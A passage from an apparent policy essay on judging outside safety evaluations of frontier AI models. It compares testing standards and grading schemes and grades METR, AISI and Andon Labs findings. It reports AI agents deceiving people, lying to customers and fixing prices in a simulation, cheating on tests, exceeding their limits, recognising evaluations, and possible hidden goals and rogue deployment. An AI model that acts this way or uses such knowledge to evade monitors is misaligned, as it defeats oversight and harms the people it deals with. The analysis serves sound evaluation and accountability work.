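It is unclear whether a fee creates financial dependence. Oddly, Accenture might meet this condition because of its size, despite its joint business with Anthropic, while a small nonprofit that earned most of its income from one developer might not. The word "operational" is also a problem, because hardly any evaluator would qualify if needing access to closed models counted as operational dependence.

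A developer may do without outside evaluators in two situations. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. To qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise. The new model must also score no higher than the earlier one on light, up-to-date tests, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Finally, there must be no known difference between the models that could be expected to raise the risk.

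A flagship model will rarely qualify for the exemption, because developers build flagships to outscore their predecessors. The exemption suits smaller and cheaper versions. A model that skipped part of the full assessment normally can't serve as a reference, so a developer can't easily use the exemption to reach a much riskier model through a series of small steps, each compared with the last. Models on the market before the Code appeared can serve as references without the full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. This exception matters less each year, as fewer new models score as low as those of mid-2025.

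The exemption works less well for tendencies. Light tests mostly measure ability, and a model that is no more capable than its predecessor could still be more inclined to deceive. The remaining condition covers only differences the developer knows about, but outside evaluators are useful partly because they find what the developer has missed.

The other situation is that the developer tried and failed to appoint qualified evaluators. It must have started searching early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. This shouldn't be hard in a field of a few dozen organisations. If the search fails, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

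The earlier example of two teams gives an idea of how large that uncertainty could be. In it, a second, independent null result lowered the chance of a hazard from 9.1% to 3.8%. A developer with only its own team's result would have to base its decision on 9.1%.

### What the public and the regulator can see

A developer that signs the Code must publish a summary of its report on a model, with a high-level account of the risk assessment and safeguards, but only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove commercially sensitive details. It does not have to publish a summary for models that qualify as similarly safe or safer.

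The AI Office can see much more than the public can. A developer must keep a detailed description of its tests and their results, and give it to the Office on request. The developer must also record the key decisions in its risk assessment, and keep the main documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The Office could therefore check whether a null result came from a thorough search, while the public would have to trust the developer's summary.

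The Code gives employees some protection. Its examples of a healthy attitude to risk include not retaliating against people who give information about systemic risks to the authorities, but they don't mention people who give it to an outside evaluator. Two of the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 said they had got into trouble for giving such information to an outside evaluator.

### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

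The AI Evaluator Forum, whose open letter set conditions for embedded evaluators, also has a 2025 general standard, AEF-1. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the launch, describes the Forum as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest. Speakers at the launch included staff from Transluce, METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, and a former acting director of CAISI.

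SecureBio helped write AEF-1, has adopted it, and explains how it meets the main conditions, which cover access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio asks for access to a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will use, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training. If it considers its access insufficient, it will say so in its public report.

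To stay independent, SecureBio takes no funding that depends on its results and lets no AI developer control its research through money or management. It chooses its own methods and writes its own interpretation of the results. It may withhold material that could help someone cause harm. It identifies such material from a standard set of dangerous questions or by consulting academics, officials and civil society groups.

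Under AEF-1, as miclchen quotes it, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for evaluations of "substantially novel systems". The EU's Code gives the same figure as an appropriate time for most risks and methods, however new the model. AEF-1's wording is stronger but covers only novel systems. An evaluator therefore can't cite AEF-1 to demand four weeks for a routine update, though it might be able to cite the Code.

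Evaluators can cite AEF-1 in negotiations, and the organisations that wrote it would benefit if developers accepted it as the norm. They would get more time and deeper access, and clients would have a reason to avoid competitors with closer ties to developers. But the organisations have also taken on duties that could embarrass them, such as admitting that a test was inadequate.

The AEF-1 standard can't make a developer agree to anything. SecureBio follows it in every assessment, yet got only four business days with GPT-6 Astra. Readers mostly gain information, because an evaluator that follows SecureBio's practice will publish how long it had the model and how this probably affected its judgment.

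SecureBio also has its own rules to guard against models that have learned its questions. It keeps one set of tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on that set with their scores on the tasks it runs for developers. For example, if a model scored 80% on the developer tasks and 60% on equally hard private ones, SecureBio might suspect that the developer tasks had leaked into the training data. It also gives developers only summary scores, so they can't tell which tasks to work on.

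### The governments' guide to automated tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of official evaluators that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The UK coordinates it, according to the British technology ministry (DSIT, 2025). In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which advises outside evaluators but is not binding.

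The guide covers only tests that a computer can mark. It expressly excludes red-teaming, and also leaves out tests of AI agents, of what models tend to do unasked, and of how much a model helps a human user. It would therefore not cover AISI's hacking exercises with Astra, Apollo's scenarios or Anthropic's trials with biologists. The guide sets no minimum for a team's time, access or independence, and leaves open what a team with few resources should do first.

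The members may have found this subject easier to agree on because a guide to marking tests properly threatens neither their aims nor their relations with developers. Their stated aim is to build trust and support the adoption of AI, and several of them run testing institutes that depend on developers' goodwill.

The guide covers a narrow subject but is useful, particularly on elicitation. A team that keeps adjusting its prompts to improve a model's score on a set of questions may end up with prompts that suit only those questions, and so overstate the model's ability. The guide recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for trying things out and, as a rule of thumb, 70% to 80% of the total for adjusting prompts and the remaining 20% to 30% for the score the team will report.

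The division has a cost. Suppose a team has 200 questions, keeps 50 for the final score, and the model answers 60% of such questions correctly. The standard error of the score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069,

or about seven percentage points, compared with about 3.5 points if the team had used all 200. A reader gets a fairer score with twice the uncertainty, unless the team has time to write more questions.

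The guide also warns that a company running a model for others can weaken it without anyone noticing, either by using less precise arithmetic to save money or by misconfiguring the software. The network advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences, but an outside team testing an unreleased model may have no published scores to use.

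The Canadian government department ISED proposes in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators be as open as possible by default. They should disclose enough for others to judge a test's quality and limits and, where feasible, to repeat it.

### Guidance from the companies under test

The developers have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum. To join, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). The members therefore supply the models that outside evaluators test, and they save money and keep more secrets if they can decide how much testing is enough.

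The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on outside assessments mainly describes current and emerging practices that its members use or have considered, on the ground that prescribed standards do not yet exist. Members engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", depending on the risk, the model and the assessor's qualifications. Assessors should have the right expertise, sound methods and good security, and should receive "only the minimum information necessary".

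The Forum's position on access is narrower than the EU's. It says that a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough for an open-ended test of the model's abilities, and that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". SecureBio's results with GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that such a version is more useful than this wording implies, since the launch candidate refused a task on which the helpful-only version set a record.

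The Forum accepts that a developer's own staff could carry out such open-ended assessments if they were sufficiently independent of the teams doing the ordinary internal tests. A separate internal team may well catch mistakes, but it has the same employer as the team it checks. Readers who see "independent assessment" in a developer's report should therefore check who employs the assessors. The EU's definition of an independent external evaluator would exclude the developer's own staff.

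OpenAI published its own guidance, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), in May 2026. It recommends ways of designing evaluations, and OpenAI hopes that these will inform emerging standards. In OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company summarises what assessments increasingly need to disclose:

- the system under test;
- the tools the model could use and the software that ran the tests;
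- the methods of elicitation;
- the resources available to the testers;
- the checks on whether the results were valid.

A null result reported with all five items would be much easier to weigh than the typical paragraph in a system card, because the items cover most of what determines the detection probability. They provide little information about the reporting probability. The list omits payments, other business and redactions, though evaluators could add them.

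OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it invites experts to test its models partly to build trust in its own evaluations. This is a legitimate aim, and high standards would serve it. But that aim also gives a company an interest in how people judge outside tests, so the company shouldn't be the only one to decide what a good test is.

The table compares the five texts. The AEF-1 entries combine its wording on time with SecureBio's account of how it meets the other conditions. A dash means that the summary of OpenAI's guidance or SecureBio's account doesn't mention the condition.

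| | EU Code | AEF-1 | International network | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary way to comply with binding law | Voluntary, for evaluators that adopt it | Advice to evaluators | Description of members' practice | Recommendations |
| Competence | Relevant doctorate, published test or three years' work; outsiders also need testing experience | — | No minimum | Expertise suited to the risk | — |
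| Time | At least 20 business days, as an example | At least 20 business days often necessary for novel systems | No minimum | Fitted to the risk | Disclose the resources available |
| Access | Adequate, with internal data where appropriate | Evaluator asks for versions with and without safeguards, and reports any shortfall | Record the version, settings and safeguards | Minimum information necessary | Disclose the system and its tools |
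| Independence | No financial, operational or management dependence | No payment that depends on results; no control by developers | No minimum | Independent judgment; may include the developer's own staff | — |
| Publication | Developer publishes a summary where necessary | Evaluator controls its own report, with limited redactions | Document methods and limits | Clear account of methods and limits | Disclose elicitation and validity checks |

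### Twenty business days in practice

Testing windows are usually recorded in calendar days or weeks, which makes them look closer to the EU's figure than they are. The dates that miclchen collected can be converted to business days, ignoring public holidays. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which is six business days. METR had five with o1-preview in September 2024. AISI had three with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the EU's figure.

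METR came closest to the EU's figure of 20 business days with GPT-5. It received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the release. It shared preliminary results on 1 August, the 17th business day counting 10 July as the first, and the evaluation itself lasted three weeks. The window met the EU's figure if counted to the release but fell short if counted to the first results. The Code has no rule on when the count should start or stop in such a case.

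In an earlier case, OpenAI opened an unreleased model to testers for much longer than four weeks. Its red teamers began work on GPT-4o in early March 2024, and the model came out on 13 May, so the work before release could have lasted about two and a half months. Nobody has published how long any one tester had access, and the testers worked on changing versions of the model.

If 20 business days are appropriate for most risks and methods, most of the recorded outside tests were too short, and their null results deserve less weight. This doesn't prove that any developer broke the Code, because several of the tests took place before it existed and it gives 20 days only as an example.

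### Why one number fits badly

A fixed number of days doesn't account for what a team has already built. AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 were useful because AISI already had its test. If a developer plans to release a slightly cheaper version of a model, an experienced team might repeat its main tests in the first week of a fixed four-week period. The release would then be held up for three more weeks even though the team had no reason to delay it, and the developer might invite outsiders less often as a result.

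Four weeks can also be far too short. Zhang and colleagues' novices worked on their biology questions for about two months, so a similar trial wouldn't fit into 20 business days even with everything prepared in advance. Apollo is to spend four months at OpenAI on its four claims. Testing a model that can work alone for days, or that recognises existing tests, may require new scenarios, and building those could take the entire four weeks.

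The number of days also doesn't show how much a team can do in each one. A developer could give every team the full 20 business days and still leave them with a weak search. In the earlier example of four teams sharing a rate-limited connection, a team that ran its long task day and night for the full four weeks could complete about 5,000 runs, which would give it only about a 40% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

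### The dispute over fixed minimums

Evaluators want a minimum testing time mainly because they depend on developers' goodwill and so have little power to negotiate. With a rule, they wouldn't have to ask for the time, and developers couldn't favour whichever evaluator accepts the shortest window. METR's October proposals for better access serve a similar purpose, though they are requests rather than rules.

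Developers argue that testing should fit the risk. The Frontier Model Forum thinks checking a developer's own work may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model near one might also need outsiders to test it by different methods. This would direct scarce evaluators to the models that most need testing.

At first, only the developer can judge how near a model is to the threshold. If its staff miss a dangerous ability, they will conclude that the model is far from the threshold and arrange a light outside test, so the test will be weakest when the developer is wrong. A minimum that applies to every new flagship model, whatever the internal results, would give some protection against this.

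Security is a stronger argument for flexibility, but it supports limits on how a team works more than it supports a short testing window. Each extra week and each extra form of access gives a thief more opportunities. The Code requires developers to take account of the security risks of deeper access, and allows them to run background checks on people who could obtain an unreleased model's weights. But developers can run these checks before the testing window opens, and a secure workstation doesn't become much more dangerous in its fourth week.

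Another proposal would give outside evaluators access to a model once ten of the developer's staff have it, rather than for a set number of days. If staff use a new model for three months before release, evaluators would get almost three months, and if staff try a minor update for four days, evaluators would get about four. The rule would also cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

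The rule would need careful drafting. A company could limit a model to nine people, or argue that the engineers training it don't count. Staff also move from one checkpoint to the next, so evaluators might spend their time repairing tests for versions nobody still uses. And the rule would bring outsiders in early, when the developer's methods are most valuable to a competitor. But the developer would find it hard to argue that a model was too sensitive for a few vetted outsiders if hundreds of its employees already used it.

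The two sides could also agree that developers give outside teams 20 business days with each flagship model by default. A developer could give less time for a minor update, but would have to publish the length of the window and the reason for shortening it. The evaluator could then say publicly whether it agreed. The Code already requires developers to record their key decisions in a form that the AI Office can request, so the main change would be to make the reason public.

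## How can these factors be combined into a grade?

Even if developers published a reason for every short testing window, readers would still have to weigh the time against the team's expertise, computing power, access and independence. Three published schemes help with parts of this. All three describe the conditions of an outside test, so readers still have to judge how far those conditions support a particular finding.

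### Three published schemes

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists six requirements, abbreviated ASPIRE, for effective outside scrutiny of the most advanced language models: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. It doesn't define levels for them. The searching attitude is the hardest to measure, but it matters because a team with every other advantage can still run through a fixed list of tests and stop there. Readers can look for signs of it, such as an odd result that the testers followed up. Proportionality helps a developer decide how much scrutiny a model needs, but it doesn't make a finished report more reliable.

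Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine access to the model, information about it and time.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, visible reasoning and removable filters | Mostly minimal, such as the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
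| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the team's data, output probabilities and control over sampling | Adds a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Adds full access to the internals and fine-tuning with a custom loss function | Adds full test reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the results |

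Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match the EU Code's three standards for "appropriate" access, though they concede that the Code is open to interpretation and that they had only information published by companies and evaluators. In January 2026 they considered AL2 clearly feasible for developers to provide. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

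AL1, the lowest level, requires 20 business days, so most of the recorded tests fall below it, however good the testers' access was. A team that could fine-tune a model but had only ten days would not qualify for any level. Charnock and colleagues allow a developer to offer different levels for different kinds of access, so readers should ask for a level for each kind.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most ambitious scheme. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a whole company, including a conclusion that its safeguards are poor.

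| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, visible reasoning, removable filters, the company's written statements | Private tests for dangerous abilities, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, past incidents, staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, checking that the tested model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
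| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Weights, training data and tamper-evident logs, with short-notice inspections | Hardware checks, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 |

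Brundage and colleagues also set out what each level would miss, which most system cards don't do. An AAL-1 audit can't detect intentional concealment or abilities that require sophisticated elicitation. At AAL-2, auditors can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but not a secret training run or problems in areas they didn't sample. Only AAL-4 should hold up against a company that is determined to cheat, and even that might fail against a completely new trick.

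The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Apollo's four months at OpenAI would meet the duration requirement for AAL-2. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce co-wrote the paper, and these organizations could gain more influence or work if companies adopted the scheme, although authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim in the paper.

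The labels mean different things in different schemes. AAL-1 includes the numerical scores behind each output but still counts as black-box, while Charnock and colleagues class those scores as grey-box. The schemes also differ in which of the five factors they leave out.

| Factor | ASPIRE | AL1–AL3 | AAL-1 to AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Counted | Left out | Counted, with accreditation from AAL-2 |
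| Time | No separate entry; presumably part of resources | Counted | Counted |
| Computing power | No separate entry; presumably part of resources | Left out | Required in general, but the levels set no amounts |
| Access | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Independence | Counted | Left out | Counted, with stricter rules at higher levels |

None of the three has a separate entry for the right to publish, which affects the reporting probability, r, more directly than a fee does.

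### What GRADE does with medical evidence

Medicine has a well-established system for grading findings called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which an international working group began developing in 2000. Reviewers use it to rate their certainty about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating by one or two levels for each serious defect and give their reasons. For example, they might lower the rating twice, from high to low, if many patients dropped out of a drug's trials and the trials covered only people much younger than those who will take it.

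GRADE has five reasons for lowering a rating, and each has a close equivalent in red-teaming.

| Reason in GRADE | Equivalent question about a red-team report |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could faulty tests, poor elicitation or ties to the developer have distorted the result? |
| Inconsistency | Did other teams or methods get a different result? |
| Indirectness | Did the team test an earlier version, or an easier task than the real harm? |
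| Imprecision | Did the team run the test often enough? |
| Publication bias | Could the developer have kept an unwelcome result from readers? |

Reviewers can also raise a rating, for instance when the known biases would have worked against the effect the studies found. Similarly, SecureBio's criticism of GPT-5.5 deserves extra credit because OpenAI was paying for the assessment.

GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately for each outcome. A drug might have high-certainty evidence that it lowers blood pressure but low-certainty evidence that it prevents strokes. Red-team reports also need a separate rating for each outcome. GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. A developer might reasonably delay a release because of a very serious danger even though the evidence for it is rated weak.

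The starting levels don't carry over to red-teaming, because it has no equivalent of the randomised trial. A working demonstration could start high, as a trial does. A null result should start at the lowest level and rise only as far as its report shows that the team could have found the hazard. If it started high, a team could keep a high rating by leaving flaws in its work out of the report.

### Adding, taking the weakest or keeping a profile

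Scoring each factor and adding the scores, the simplest way to combine them, fails because it can give the same total to teams whose null results are not equally informative. Suppose one team has a detection probability, d, of 0.95 but a reporting probability of only 0.05, while another has 0.5 for both. Each pair adds up to 1. By the formula for null results, a reader who starts from a 20% chance that the hazard is present should lower it to 19.2% after a null result from the first team, and to 15.8% after one from the second.

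More skill barely helps the silenced team, because the probabilities d and r are multiplied and their product is close to zero when either one is. Raising d to 1 would leave the chance at 19.2% after rounding, while raising r to 0.5 instead would lower it to 11.6%.

Something similar happens within d. The testers have to get the model to show the hazard, do so in the time they have, and recognise the hazard when they see it. Even excellent virologists with months for testing will learn little about a model's biological knowledge if they can test only a version that refuses their questions.

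Another option is to grade the report by its weakest factor. This avoids the worst mistake of adding, because a product of probabilities can never exceed the smallest of them. But the smallest factor is only an upper limit on the product. A team with d = 0.9 and r = 0.3 gets the same grade as a team with 0.3 for both, even though a null result leaves a chance of 15.4% for the first team and 18.5% for the second.

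It can also be too harsh, because some factors partly make up for others. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities let a team get steadier results from fewer samples, and that fuller information about the model helps the team interpret those results faster, so either can partly offset a short testing period. They also warn that kinds of access aren't generally interchangeable. Some hidden triggers are very hard to find with black-box access, even for a team with the complete training data.

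A profile lists every factor without combining them. It loses the least information but leaves the hardest step to the reader, and a busy official will probably just count the good marks.

The author prefers a compromise. The grader publishes the whole profile, then takes one claim at a time and identifies the factors it depends on. The weakest of these factors, after allowing for anything that offsets it, sets the highest grade the claim can receive. Other weaknesses can lower the grade further, but strengths elsewhere cannot raise it above that limit.

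Three grades are enough. The author would grade a null result as *strong* support if it should lower a reader's estimate from 20% to 10% or less, which takes a dr of at least about 0.56. It gives *no* support if it should lower that estimate by less than one percentage point (a dr below about 0.06), and *weak* support if it falls in between. A positive finding is strong if outsiders can confirm it or a false alarm is very unlikely, and weak if another explanation is still plausible.

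### Why the grade belongs to a claim

A single grade for a team would hide large differences between its reports. For example, METR published a report in May 2026 on four companies that had no right to approve it. Its post on GPT-5.6 Sol a month later needed OpenAI's approval. METR's skills can't have changed much in that month, but it had less freedom to publish the post.

Even under identical terms, good work on hacking earns a report no credit for biological dangers that the team never looked for.

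A grade also needs a date and a model version. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions a finding depends on, and that the finding should expire when those conditions change. If a developer removes a filter in June, a strong grade from May for the product with the filter no longer applies.

The three gradings below apply this rule. The grades and reasons are the author's judgement, and neither the evaluators nor the developers have endorsed them.

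### METR on GPT-5, August 2025

METR's main conclusion was that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside human control.

METR specialises in this kind of risk. It had about three weeks for the work. OpenAI gave it free access, and METR took no fee. METR could see the model's reasoning and used an AI system to review it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review found many cases of cheating on tests and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also filled in an "assurance checklist", part of the same exchange as its attestation about internal results. METR said the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

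OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. On the forum LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato said the redactions covered details and wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim findings of 1 August. He said they did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that METR had not intended the report as robust formal oversight. The profile resembles AAL-1, with a few weeks of testing, visible reasoning and heavy reliance on the company's statements.

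| Claim | Author's grade | Author's reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 sometimes cheated on tests | Strong | METR caught it many times |
| GPT-5 could not automate AI research or survive on its own | Strong | The right specialists had three weeks and could read the reasoning |
| GPT-5 was not hiding its abilities | Weak | Written reasoning can omit things, and readers can't see the checklist |
| Slightly better successors would be safe too | Weak | METR was forecasting the behaviour of models it had not tested |
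| GPT-5 could not help anyone make a biological weapon | None | METR did not look for this |

The grades for the second and third claims can differ this much without conflicting, even though a model that hides its abilities could fool any test of them. As a guess, suppose that nine in ten models with such an ability would show it openly, and that METR would expose a third of those that hid it. METR's d would then be about 0.93 for the ability and only 0.33 for the hiding.

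The strong grade for the second claim also depends on r. With d at 0.93, the grade holds only if an alarming finding had at least a 60% chance of getting past OpenAI's review. The author thinks this is likely, because METR's silence after testing a flagship model would have been conspicuous, but outsiders can't verify it.

In November 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk incremental improvement, which fits the forecast about successors. It estimated that the model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR's later judgement isn't an independent check on the forecast, because the same team made both and OpenAI had to approve the second report as well.

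### The outside tests of Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026

Several outside teams tested Opus 4.6 under very different conditions, so a single grade for its "external testing" would mean little. AISI had three working days, CAISI had a week each for biology and hacking, and Apollo stopped before making a formal assessment. The teams worked within their own specialisms. Anthropic's own system card includes AISI's limitations and Apollo's refusal to draw a conclusion, which is a good sign for the reporting.

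Another reason for caution in AISI's results is that a model that recognizes a test could behave better in it. When shown a single simulated interaction, Opus 4.6 identified it as an evaluation 45.5% of the time, compared with 15% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

Andon Labs made a positive finding almost by accident while measuring how well Opus 4.6 could run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model achieved the best performance yet on the test, but it also arranged prices with competitors and lied to suppliers and customers. In one case it promised a customer a refund, then reasoned that it could save money by not paying. Its instructions said that only its final bank balance would count and that it should do what it takes to maximise profits. Anthropic called such wording unusually direct and was unsure how far it explained the behaviour.

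| Claim | Author's grade | Author's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can find unknown software flaws | Strong | Software maintainers can check the flaws that CAISI's testers found with it |
| It will lie and fix prices in a simulated business when told that only profit counts | Strong | Andon Labs had records of its reasoning and messages |
| It would do the same in ordinary commercial use | Weak | The simulation and the instructions may have caused the behaviour |
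| It does not readily sabotage AI safety research | Weak | AISI found no case, but had three days and few scenarios |
| It has no dangerous hidden goals | None | AISI tried one kind of sabotage, and Apollo disclaimed its own result |
| It could not help anyone make a biological weapon | None | The system card gives no result from CAISI's biology tests |

Anthropic later cited the outside tests as evidence about hidden goals. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 quotes the company's claim that its alignment assessment had "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals". Anthropic's sources for this claim included external testing, simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internals and monitoring of its use. The other sources may justify the claim, but in the author's judgement the outside tests add almost no support, because only AISI's result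 bears on hidden goals and that result is very narrow.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents that companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the report on 19 May. The window was 21 business days, counting public holidays, which is just over the EU's figure of 20 days, but METR assessed four companies in that time. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning, and a wide range of confidential information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast its progress was. METR wrote a private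 report for each company, agreed with each one which confidential information it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

METR took no payment for the work. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they had other ways to influence it:

- A company could leave silently at any time before it approved confidential information for publication.
- It could redact or anonymise confidential information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
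- It received a draft a week before the planned publication date, as a notice and not for approval. METR made minor edits and additions in response to comments.

METR said that no unmarked redaction was important to its conclusions, though some colourful supporting details were cut. It also said that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. It challenged relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

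METR assessed the agents' abilities using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. It assessed their behaviour using incidents from public documents, the companies' private reports and its own tests, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the job or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

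METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust. It expected this to change within months.

| Claim | Author's grade | Author's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents sometimes deceived people or exceeded their limits on hard tasks | Strong | The incidents came from several sources, and the companies had no reason to invent them |
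| Agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment | Weak | METR had to judge how separate pieces of evidence fit together |
| They could not have sustained a large one against a determined company | Weak | METR relied partly on what the companies chose to show it |
| One of the four companies was safer than another | None | METR avoided such comparisons |
| Other companies, or the same four a year later, face no greater risk | None | METR did not study other companies and expected the risk to grow |

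The terms weaken the reassuring claims more than the alarming ones, because a company could remove evidence that made it look bad but had no motive to add any. Readers can therefore treat the reported incidents as a minimum.

The right to leave silently creates a problem that the formula for a single company doesn't capture. If ten companies join such an exercise and METR finds a serious problem in the only two that have one, those two can leave. If they do, METR can still publish an accurate report on the other eight, but readers will think the industry is in better shape than it is. METR could prevent this by publishing the number of companies that started, without naming those that left.

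METR told its supporters that this was the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development, and that METR could limit its estimate of the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". The author agrees that the assessment was better than a test of one model just before release. It covered models in internal use, and its scope went beyond AAL-1, although its month of work fell short of AAL-2. But the silent exits and unmarked redactions are also caveats, and METR called for clearer standards on disclosure in future assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a further exercise for August to October 2026.

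### Four objections to grading

The most serious objection is that nobody has shown that reports with better grades are more accurate. The three published schemes and the rule used here all rest on argument and on experience from other fields. A factor that seems important might matter little in practice. In *AuditBench*, for example, white-box tools made little difference to the agent that used them. Until someone tests the grades, readers should use them to organise questions about a report, not to measure its accuracy.

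Numerical grades such as "AAL-2" also look more precise than the judgments behind them, and a score of 73 out of 100 would look even more exact. Three broad grades reduce the problem, because a grader who guesses a dr of 0.6 and one who guesses 0.9 will both write "strong", though they could still disagree near a boundary. When Anthropic's reviewers rated attacks on its early models, they often disagreed about whether an attack had even succeeded. Two people should therefore grade each report separately and publish any differences.

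Candid teams may get lower grades than secretive ones. METR listed the ways its four participants could influence its report. A team that worked under the same terms but didn't mention them would look more independent. To avoid rewarding that omission, the grader should assume the worst about terms a report doesn't disclose. For example, if a report doesn't state whether the developer could veto it, the grader should assume that the developer could. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar rule for auditors, who would draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company withheld information without a good reason, as financial auditors do. A team can then only gain by describing its terms. A confidentiality agreement might forbid this, but the team could at least negotiate the right to say that it can't discuss its terms.

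Grading each claim separately also protects candid teams. Apollo's refusal to vouch for Opus 4.6 adds no support to the claim about hidden goals, as Apollo intended, but it doesn't lower the grade of anything else Apollo publishes.

Finally, developers could shop for easy grades. A company might choose a lenient grader, or commission a thorough test of a claim that nobody doubted and advertise the resulting grade of "strong". A fixed list of claims would make the second tactic harder. If every flagship model needed a grade for biological weapons, hacking, sabotage and hidden goals, any hazard that wasn't tested would be listed with a grade of "none".

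Someone other than the developer has to appoint the graders, so that companies can't choose lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for published assessments of audits and auditors. They also want governments to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States. Insurers would be useful funders because they lose money if a grade is too generous. Neither evaluators nor developers should grade their own reports, because both have an interest in a lenient grade.

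### Testing the grades

The most direct way to test a grading rule is to use models with planted flaws. Researchers could give several teams the same set of models, some with a hidden ability or unwanted behavior and some without. The set needs clean models because a team that reported a flaw in every model would otherwise get a perfect score. The researchers would vary the teams' time, computing power and access. Before the work began, graders who didn't know which models were flawed would predict how well each team would do on each kind of flaw. If teams with high grades found no more flaws than teams with low grades, the grading rule would be wrong.

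The set of flawed models would need to be fairly large. Suppose a team with a strong grade finds 80% of the flaws and a team with a weak grade finds 40%. If each team tests five models, the standard error of the difference between their detection rates is about 28 percentage points, so a 40-point gap could easily be luck. With 20 models each, the standard error falls to about 14 points, and a 40-point gap would be hard to dismiss as luck.

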